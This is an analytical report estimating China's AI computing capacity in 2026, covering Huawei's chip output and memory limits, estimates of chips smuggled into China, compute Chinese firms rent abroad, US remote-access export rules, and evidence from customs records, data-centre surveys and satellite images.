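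The largest figure in the table, for the 950PR, is Huawei's plan. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported it in March, citing two people with knowledge of the matter who expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI checked that CXMT had enough ordinary memory for it. The 1.5 million total matches Huawei's own expectation, as reported by the Wall Street Journal, but this is weak confirmation because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a reported Huawei plan.

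Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a combined compute of 23 million H100e. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei. Nvidia's chips also average 3.9 H100e each, 6.6 times the average for Huawei's, which is 0.59 H100e if its output is the published 880,000 H100e. The two differences multiply to a 26-fold gap in compute, which Epoch AI rounds to 25-fold. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

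Plausible changes to Huawei's chip mix would not narrow the gap with Nvidia much. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market-research firm, cites a plan for about 600,000 910Cs out of 1.6 million Ascend chips. Raising the 910C count to 600,000 would add about 130,000 H100e and bring Huawei to 4.4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

### After the stockpile runs out

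Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiled HBM in 2026. The 910Cs that depend on foreign memory make up 29% of Huawei's estimated chips that year but 38% of its compute. Replacing them in 2027 would take about 650,000 extra 950DTs, 2.7 times the number that Chinese HBM supports in 2026.

CXMT decides how quickly that can happen, and it has little commercial reason to hurry. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT put only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month into HBM. About 35% of its HBM dies pass their tests and about 70% of the resulting stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is around 25%. Ordinary memory gives more than three times as many bits per wafer and earns higher margins amid a worldwide shortage. CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project.

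Wang and colleagues still forecast 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028, because they expect the Chinese government to push CXMT to expand HBM production. Epoch AI uses the same wafer estimates, so its forecast depends on the same assumption about the government. It treats each figure as a year-end rate and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, which together cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers buy more. By September 2026 Cambricon and T-Head were testing a newer generation of CXMT's HBM, then in small-scale production, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

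Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. In 2026 the gap is nearly 200-fold, mostly because Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM. Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11-fold and its advantage in compute per gigabyte to rise to 9-fold, as its chips improve faster than Huawei's, which would leave a total gap of about 100-fold. The 9-fold figure is uncertain because Nvidia had not settled how much memory its 2028 chips will carry.

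The 1 million figure excludes chips like the 950PR, which do not need HBM. Making 750,000 of these chips in 2028 would add about 380,000 H100e, or 0.4% of Nvidia's output, although Huawei's published plans include no such chip after the 950. Measuring output in H100e also somewhat understates Huawei's position. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

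A much larger supply of foreign memory would raise Huawei's output more. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output then rises to roughly 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also considered a generous scenario for 2030 in which Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. By 2030, the processors themselves would limit Huawei more than memory. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process before the end of the decade. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking processor layers, but not in its Ascend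 chips until 2030.

### What reached customers in 2026

Shipment counts for 2026 are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. The market-research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. The planned timing of 950PR shipments makes that possible.

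IDC's figures also give a rough idea of the smaller makers' growth. T-Head had 7% of the 2 million chips shipped in China in six months, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, or about 380,000 chips in total. ChinaTalk counts 1 million chips from these four companies to date. If the 380,000 were a similar mix of chips, they added nearly 70,000 H100e. Huawei's chips would have added between 290,000 and 440,000 H100e, depending on how many were 910Cs.

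IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in China over the same period without specifying the models, so the total may include smuggled chips. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claimed in the autumn that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China. Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia since June, but it cited its own market data and conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

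Huawei's projected revenue looks low for 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a projection based on orders that Huawei had already received. Spread over 1.5 million chips, $12 billion comes to $8,000 each, yet the cheapest of the three models, the 950PR, sold for 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) at the start of the year. At that price or higher, $12 billion would pay for fewer than 1.5 million chips, but Huawei may charge large customers less, and later orders would add to the total.

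Prices since then point to a shortage of memory. The Standard reported in September that the 950DT was quoted at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,500), 20–50% more than two months earlier. Chinese chip makers were buying HBM on the grey market at several times the price abroad. Epoch AI had calculated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, assuming a 950DT price of $20,000. At the September price, the ratio is more than 6.

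The 950DT is also the most uncertain part of Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei began offering the chip through its own cloud service in August, and one of the first clusters, in Shanghai, can hold up to 1,024 of them, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. In December the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) that some customers who had ordered in the previous two months would wait until the second half of 2027 for delivery. Xu said the large 950DT systems for training were still in testing, with volume supply due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

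Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 therefore looks too high, at least as a count of chips delivered to customers. If none had arrived by the end of the year, Huawei's output would be about 720,000 H100e, or 3.1% of Nvidia's. The evidence for the 910C is firmer. Xu said that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", systems that link hundreds of chips. If each has the standard 384 chips, together they hold more than 384,000 910Cs.

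## Smuggled chips and compute rented abroad

Company accounts and production data miss chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Together these account for about 1.5 million of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, or 52%. No vendor records them as sales to China, so analysts start from court cases and news reports, then estimate how much those have missed.

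### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers controlled chips that people physically moved into China by the end of 2025. Every such chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain, which Epoch AI calls diversion, and then reach a buyer in China, which it calls resale. Epoch AI modelled the two steps separately. Both models count the same chips, so their results should roughly agree, and adding them would count every chip twice.

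The diversion model starts from 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or gone missing. The cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute. In the larger one, the US Department of Justice charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages of the indictment suggest they think most of the hardware did. The model therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the amount that reached China.

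The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 chips, about 111,000 H100e, as possibly smuggled, and its low estimate for this case is zero. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in the database.

Epoch AI then discounts the alleged total for false or exaggerated reports and for chips that never arrived, and scales up the remainder to allow for smuggling that nobody has found:

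smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the fraction of smuggled compute that has been discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for other concealed crimes, such as tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It assumes that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

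The model's median result is 530,000 H100e. At a 25% detection rate, this implies that about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100e are left after the discounts. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives the following totals:

| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled compute through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 530,000 H100e |
| 60% | 220,000 H100e |
| 80% | 165,000 H100e |

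Varying the detection rate alone changes the estimate eightfold, and the model's full 90% range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is only slightly wider. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI is also not entirely consistent about the rate's upper limit, which a footnote gives as 60%. Using that figure would raise the bottom of the range but leave the top unchanged.

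C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, also believes that much smuggling goes unseen. It calls its own count of diverted chips almost certainly too low, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. This supports a detection rate well below 100% but does not help to choose between 10% and 60%.

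### The market inside China

The resale model avoids the detection rate by counting sellers. Reselling controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise, and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell such chips. Following an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips that each one sells. It then divides by the share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers, because some buyers arrange their own imports:

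smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through dealers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each sold between 204 and 12,000 smuggled chips, and that a median share of 82% of all smuggled chips went through dealers. The range for chips per seller is very wide because some dealers reported orders of dozens of chips and others reported thousands. If 75 sellers had sold 1,600 chips each, roughly the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, the total would be 120,000. Dividing by 0.82 to include chips that didn't go through dealers gives about 146,000 smuggled chips.

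Sales of smuggled chips probably rose in 2025. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers bought more than $1 billion of them from April to July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 to China, including almost $400 million from one dealer. For those months, Epoch AI raises its upper limit on sales per seller to a rate of 40,000 chips a year. It also widens its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists counted them that year.

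The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because the model multiplies the number of sellers by the sales of each, both uncertain, and some simulation runs draw high values for both.

Epoch AI averages the two models' simulation draws, giving the diversion model more weight because indictments include specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is still closer to the resale model's result because high draws raise an average more than low draws lower it. For example, a draw of 250,000 from one model and 2 million from the other average 1.1 million, well above either model's median.

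Averaging also makes the estimate look more certain than either model's own estimate. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is above the diversion model's 180,000 and the resale model's 230,000. This is reasonable only if the two models' errors are unrelated, but both models depend on much of the same journalism, and five cases appear in both databases. If reporters exaggerated the trade, both models would be too high. A cautious reader might use a lower limit of about 200,000, though Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000.

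### How the estimates compare

CNAS's Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used their figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table shows the medians.

| Estimate | 2024, chips | 2024, H100e | 2025, chips | 2025, H100e | Total, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – | – |
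| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

CNAS's 136,000 chips equal only 103,000 H100e because CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e. With CNAS's mix of chips, ChinaTalk's total would fall to about 415,000 H100e. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that only about 17% of the chips were A100s, which would make ChinaTalk's one-to-one conversion nearly right.

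Most of the gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI comes from 2025. Epoch AI counts 64,000 more chips that year, which explains a little over half of the 168,000 H100e difference. The rest comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells such as the B200, at about 2.5 H100e each. It cites the Supermicro indictment, the missing Megaspeed chips and the Financial Times's reporting, all of which suggest that Blackwells were common.

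These three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's starts from CNAS's total, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's method and several of its ranges. The diversion model adds the most new evidence, but single cases strongly affect both it and ChinaTalk's simulation. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after the Supermicro charges became public.

Trade records provide a partial check that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials, but buyers have less reason to hide the delivery from Chinese officials. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling.

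If the difference consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent roughly 140,000 H100e at the prices in the Financial Times's report, or 210,000 at the manufacturers' prices in the Megaspeed case. That would be between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's central estimate, through one country. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, so the difference may include some of the same missing chips.

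Trade records also differ for legitimate reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they expect the goods to go. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Some servers may also contain no AI chips. The discrepancy makes a total near zero less likely, but it cannot show whether 450,000 or 660,000 is closer to the truth.

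None of these totals extends into 2026. Epoch AI expected smuggling to fall because looser US export rules would reduce the incentive and the break-up of several large operations would reduce the supply. The first reason has since weakened, because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Eastland reported in December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

### Compute rented abroad

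Renting abroad gives a Chinese company the use of chips that it could not legally import, such as Blackwells.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms could use about 1,026,000 H100e of compute rented abroad, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation starts with known projects and gives each a range of sizes, which is narrower where reporting confirms the number of chips. A cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance affects the result most. Other projects include those of Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia, and a facility with a known number of chips that the Chinese company INF Tech uses. The simulation then adds ranges for rentals in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents, and applies a multiplier for compute that nobody has found.

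ChinaTalk calls its rental estimate its most uncertain, yet the upper limit is only three times the lower limit, compared with seven times for its smuggling estimate, so the rental range is probably too narrow. The range depends on the ranges the analyst chose for known projects and on the multiplier, for which there is little evidence. ChinaTalk warns that rentals from neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, are the least understood part and might change the total greatly.

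King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set lower and upper limits instead. For the lower limit, she added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported, about 670,000 H100e. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left about 16 million, and then the compute that American AI laboratories were using, which left about 11 million. Examining the buyers that Epoch AI cannot identify reduced this to about 9 million.

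The 9 million is the amount commercially available to rent worldwide, including chips that other customers were already using. Chinese firms would need about 11% of it to reach ChinaTalk's median and 7% to reach King's lower limit. King thinks the true amount is probably around 670,000 if the reports are accurate. But the reports cannot include deals that stayed secret, so the true amount seems more likely to fall between her figure and ChinaTalk's than at her lower limit.

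ChinaTalk's later work also suggests a smaller share. Its April 2026 figures implied that rented compute was 36% of China's supply, but in November it put the share at about a fifth, which would be 570,000 H100e of April's total. The two shares are not directly comparable because the total had grown by November, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the April median was somewhat high.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. ChinaTalk's median equals 27 contracts of that size. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new compute in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, which is most of the chips' working lives.

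### Why rented chips can count twice

Epoch AI counts chips by owner, while ChinaTalk counts them by use, so comparing Epoch AI's American figure with ChinaTalk's Chinese figure counts Oracle's chips in Johor twice.

The table compares the five US hyperscalers' 14 million H100e with ChinaTalk's figures for China, and its last row assumes that all the rented chips belong to those five companies.

| How the comparison treats rented chips | Five US companies | China | Ratio |
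|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them only for their owners | 14.0 million | 1.8 million | 7.7 to 1 |
| Counts them on both sides | 14.0 million | 2.8 million | 4.9 to 1 |
| Counts them only for their users | 13.0 million | 2.8 million | 4.6 to 1 |

Double counting rented chips changes the ratio of American to Chinese compute only slightly. Assigning the chips to their user instead of their owner changes it much more, because rented chips are about 7% of the American total but more than a third of the Chinese total. The ratios are illustrative, since other US companies also own chips and some of the rented compute belongs to Asian or European firms.

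Chips that are only available to rent are harder to assign to one country's users. A chip on a long-term contract clearly counts toward its tenant's country, but one that a cloud company offers by the hour may serve Chinese and American customers on the same day. That is a good reason not to add King's 9 million to either country's total.

Counts of smuggled and rented chips can also overlap. Megaspeed is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Counting all 136,000 of its chips as available to rent would include the 50,000 missing ones that Epoch AI treats as possibly smuggled.

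### Can Chinese firms train on rented chips?

In April 2026 ChinaTalk argued that Chinese firms probably could not use rented compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data from one place to another. If so, more than a third of China's estimated compute would be useless for building leading models. A reader commented that latency should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle.

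Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, and light in a fibre-optic cable needs at least 45 milliseconds to make the round trip. That delay would cripple a training run split between the two places, because the chips in a run must constantly exchange results. A run inside one data centre in Johor does not have that problem. Engineers in China send instructions and training data there and bring back the finished model, and the delay makes no practical difference to those transfers.

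Moving the data is feasible too. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, is about 60 terabytes and fits on a few large hard drives. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with drives of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. This case does not show how common the practice was, but it suggests that distance was not a barrier.

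Two larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, have also used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk, which had earlier treated rented compute as unsuitable, included rented chips in its November estimate of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models.

The argument about data rules is plausible but has less evidence behind it. It probably applies more to some kinds of work than others. Developers first train a language model largely on public text, which contains fewer records about a company's own users. Later refinement may use customer conversations, and answering Chinese users from Johor would mean sending their questions abroad. If the data rules are the main constraint, rented chips would suit large training runs better than serving users in China, which is the opposite of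 what ChinaTalk first concluded.

### The law on remote access

US export rules appeared to allow these rentals until November 2026. Since 17 November 2023, shipping advanced chips to a company headquartered in China has required a licence, even for use at a site elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the cloud company shipped nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

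BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this from 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS says the rule is meant to hinder those companies from training advanced models on American chips. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's contract in Japan is about 50 times the threshold.

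The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a linked system. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts using them to provide that much compute to Chinese firms, its operator needs a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

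Commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media, are exempt. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose video apps depend on them. Chips it rents for that purpose would still count towards the compute China can use, but ByteDance could not freely switch them to training language models.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence no matter who rents them, unless they are going to American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The law firm Holland & Knight's December summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

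Lawyers disagree with BIS about rentals before November. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited them, because it covered chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly say it covered computing delivered as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed a new law.

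That bill had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Nvidia also said it would stop selling to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Congress was considering a separate measure, the AI Overwatch Act, to which the White House had added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to include that act in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported, but Congress had not yet passed it. The comment period on the BIS rule runs until 19 January 2027, after which BIS could still amend the rule.

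## Where the chips are: customs records, data-centre surveys and official statistics

AI chips usually leave evidence of which country they are in, whoever owns or rents them. Customs offices record servers that cross a border, satellites photograph data centres, and governments may count a site's capacity in a national total. Customs data and the Chinese government's own total both imply that about 8–10% of the world's AI compute is in China. An older survey of data centres put the share at 15%.

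### Customs records

Epoch AI's shares of the compute added since 2022, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, come from a database of AI chip imports that it published on 27 October 2026 and updated on 12 November. The basic arithmetic of any such estimate is:

compute added in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

All other countries account for the remaining 18%. Domestic production matters most for China, because Huawei's finished chips never cross a border. Most of the chips in American data centres come from factories in Taiwan, so they pass through customs at least once.

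A customs record gives a product code, a value in dollars and the countries involved. It does not give the chip's model, and no international code covers AI chips alone. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, which tracks the trade up to 2023, uses the codes for processors and for servers and related machines as stand-ins. The processor code is a poor match for AI chips. World imports under it fell 15% in 2023, when companies were running down their stocks of ordinary chips, even though the AI compute sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year.

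American records have a different problem, because many chips probably arrive inside servers, phones and other goods, which customs offices record under other codes. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank, calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production, on top of the roughly 10% it makes at home. Yet the country reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world total. An estimate of American AI compute based on the chip codes would therefore miss most of it.

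Re-exports can cause the same chips to be counted twice. If a company in Taiwan ships $100 million of servers to Hong Kong and a dealer there sends them on to Shenzhen, Hong Kong and mainland China both report $100 million of imports, because United Nations trade data treat them as separate territories. Subtracting Hong Kong's exports from its imports removes the double count only if the dealer declared the second shipment and used the same product code.

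When two countries' trade records disagree, the analyst's choice between them can change the estimate of how many chips each country has. If the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian server trade consisted entirely of AI servers, using Malaysia's records instead of China's would lower China's estimated share of the world's compute by about one percentage point. Smuggled servers that neither country recorded correctly would be missing from China's total.

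### Counting data centres one by one

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of individual sites. It compiles public information on just over 500 systems from January 2019 to early 2025, plus some older ones. To be included, a system needed to have its chips on one campus and, when it started operating, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100e.

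The researchers searched the web in 12-day windows covering the whole period and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results. More than 20,000 pages yielded about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. The researchers kept that part of their method private, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had sometimes lost content or begun to spread malware.

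In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total 16-bit performance in the survey and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. In H100e the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, nearly 8 to 1. The ratios differ because Pilz and colleagues calculated H100e by dividing each system's speed in the shortest number format its chips could handle by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that cannot calculate in 8 bits therefore counts for about half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. Dividing the Chinese systems' 16-bit performance by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 190,000 H100e instead of 110,000.

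The survey covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Low coverage distorts national shares only if it differs between countries, but even a moderate difference matters. If the researchers found 15% of the compute outside China but only 7.5% of the compute inside it, China's true share was 26%. If they instead found 30% of the compute inside China, its true share was 8%.

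The evidence on how well the survey covers China is mixed. Pilz and colleagues found between 20% and 37% of all H100s but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for China. They found 43% of the chips that Meta reportedly owned, 3% of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. These figures suggest that the survey undercounted China, but many Chinese owners announce a system's performance without naming its chips, so their systems appear in the national total but not in the counts by chip. Compared with an IDC estimate, the survey's Chinese total implies coverage of 10–20%, similar to its coverage of the world as a whole.

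The IDC comparison also shows that the survey's coverage was unsteady. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, the survey's Chinese total grew 3.5-fold and IDC's grew 1.7-fold, so about half of the survey's growth came from better coverage. In the survey, China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. Pilz and colleagues were not sure whether the rise was real.

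Gaps in the American data, by contrast, inflate the Chinese share. The survey included less than 4% of Google's TPUs, though Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Leaving out a single system, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, would have cut the American share to 70% and raised the Chinese share to 19%. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and more 16-bit performance than all the Chinese systems in the survey combined.

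Chinese sites are hard to survey partly because their owners have reasons to stay quiet. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions on the companies and centres involved. Owners of smuggled chips have even more to hide. Local governments also publish totals for whole regions, and some sources count server racks instead of chips. China Daily (2026) reported that Guizhou province had more than 150 exaFLOPS of computing power in 2025 and that 50 data centres were built or under construction there. Nobody can divide that total among the 50 sites without further information. (One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸, or a billion billion, calculations per second.)

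For these reasons the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's survey data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Its staff left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they had too little information on Chinese projects.

### One campus from above: Huawei's Horinger site

Satellite images give more detail about individual sites, including those whose owners publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e running by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of IT power (the electricity the servers can draw, excluding cooling).

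The first step is to find out which buildings are working. A structurally complete building may still be empty, so Epoch AI looks at the fans on the cooling towers in satellite images. The satellite's camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. In March 2026, Building 1 had water vapour above some of its towers. Building 4 had towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI added it to the total.

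The cooling equipment also gives an idea of the power, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. The number and size of the cooling units therefore limit how much power the servers can draw. Epoch AI uses this to tell AI buildings from ordinary ones, and it left out the campus's North Zone, which lacks the cooling capacity that AI chips need.

In the last step, Epoch AI converts power and capacity into compute, using Huawei's disclosures, the chips available at the time and their efficiency. It assumes that Horinger uses a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that the racks are about 76% full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone.

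| Building added | Date in operation | Campus total, H100e | Campus IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| Building 4 | May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| Building 5 | August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| Building 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| Building 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The dates and power figures are probably more reliable than the compute figures, because images show buildings and cooling towers but not the chips inside. The occupancy rate alone could change the total a lot. The three buildings running in August would hold about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full, and about 53,000 if half were.

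170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e is about 2,100 watts per H100e. CoreWeave added about 1,470 watts of capacity for each Nvidia chip in 2024. If both figures are right, Huawei's chips need over 40% more electricity to do the same amount of computing. China can generate the electricity, but a Chinese campus using Huawei chips would have less compute than an Nvidia campus with the same power capacity.

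Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, more than Pilz and colleagues found in the whole United States in March 2025. Even with full racks, Horinger would have about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity. Other Chinese campuses may be larger, so the comparison is better evidence about Huawei's own sites than about China as a whole.

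Official openings are a weak guide to how much capacity is running. Horinger held its groundbreaking ceremony in October 2023, 20 months before its first building began operating. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reported that a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, entered operation in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. That is about 12 times Horinger's IT power, but it is the capacity of the finished campus, which may take years to fill.

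### The Chinese government's total

China's government publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing capacity, meaning compute suited to AI. At a press conference on 21 January 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, gave a figure of 1,590 exaFLOPS for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). Three months later he gave a total of 1,882 exaFLOPS for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

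A speed in exaFLOPS means little unless the source also gives the precision, the length of the numbers in the calculation. The precision appears in the annual *Digital China* report of the National Data Administration, a separate government agency. According to Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, the report gives the total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaFLOPS at 16 bits, which is the same 1,590 exaFLOPS. Dividing this total by the H100's 16-bit speed gives:

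1,590,000 petaFLOPS ÷ 0.989 petaFLOPS per H100 = about 1.6 million H100e

| Precision of the 1,590 exaFLOPS | Speed of one H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.067 petaFLOPS | 23.7 million |
| 16-bit | 0.989 petaFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| 8-bit | 1.979 petaFLOPS | 0.8 million |

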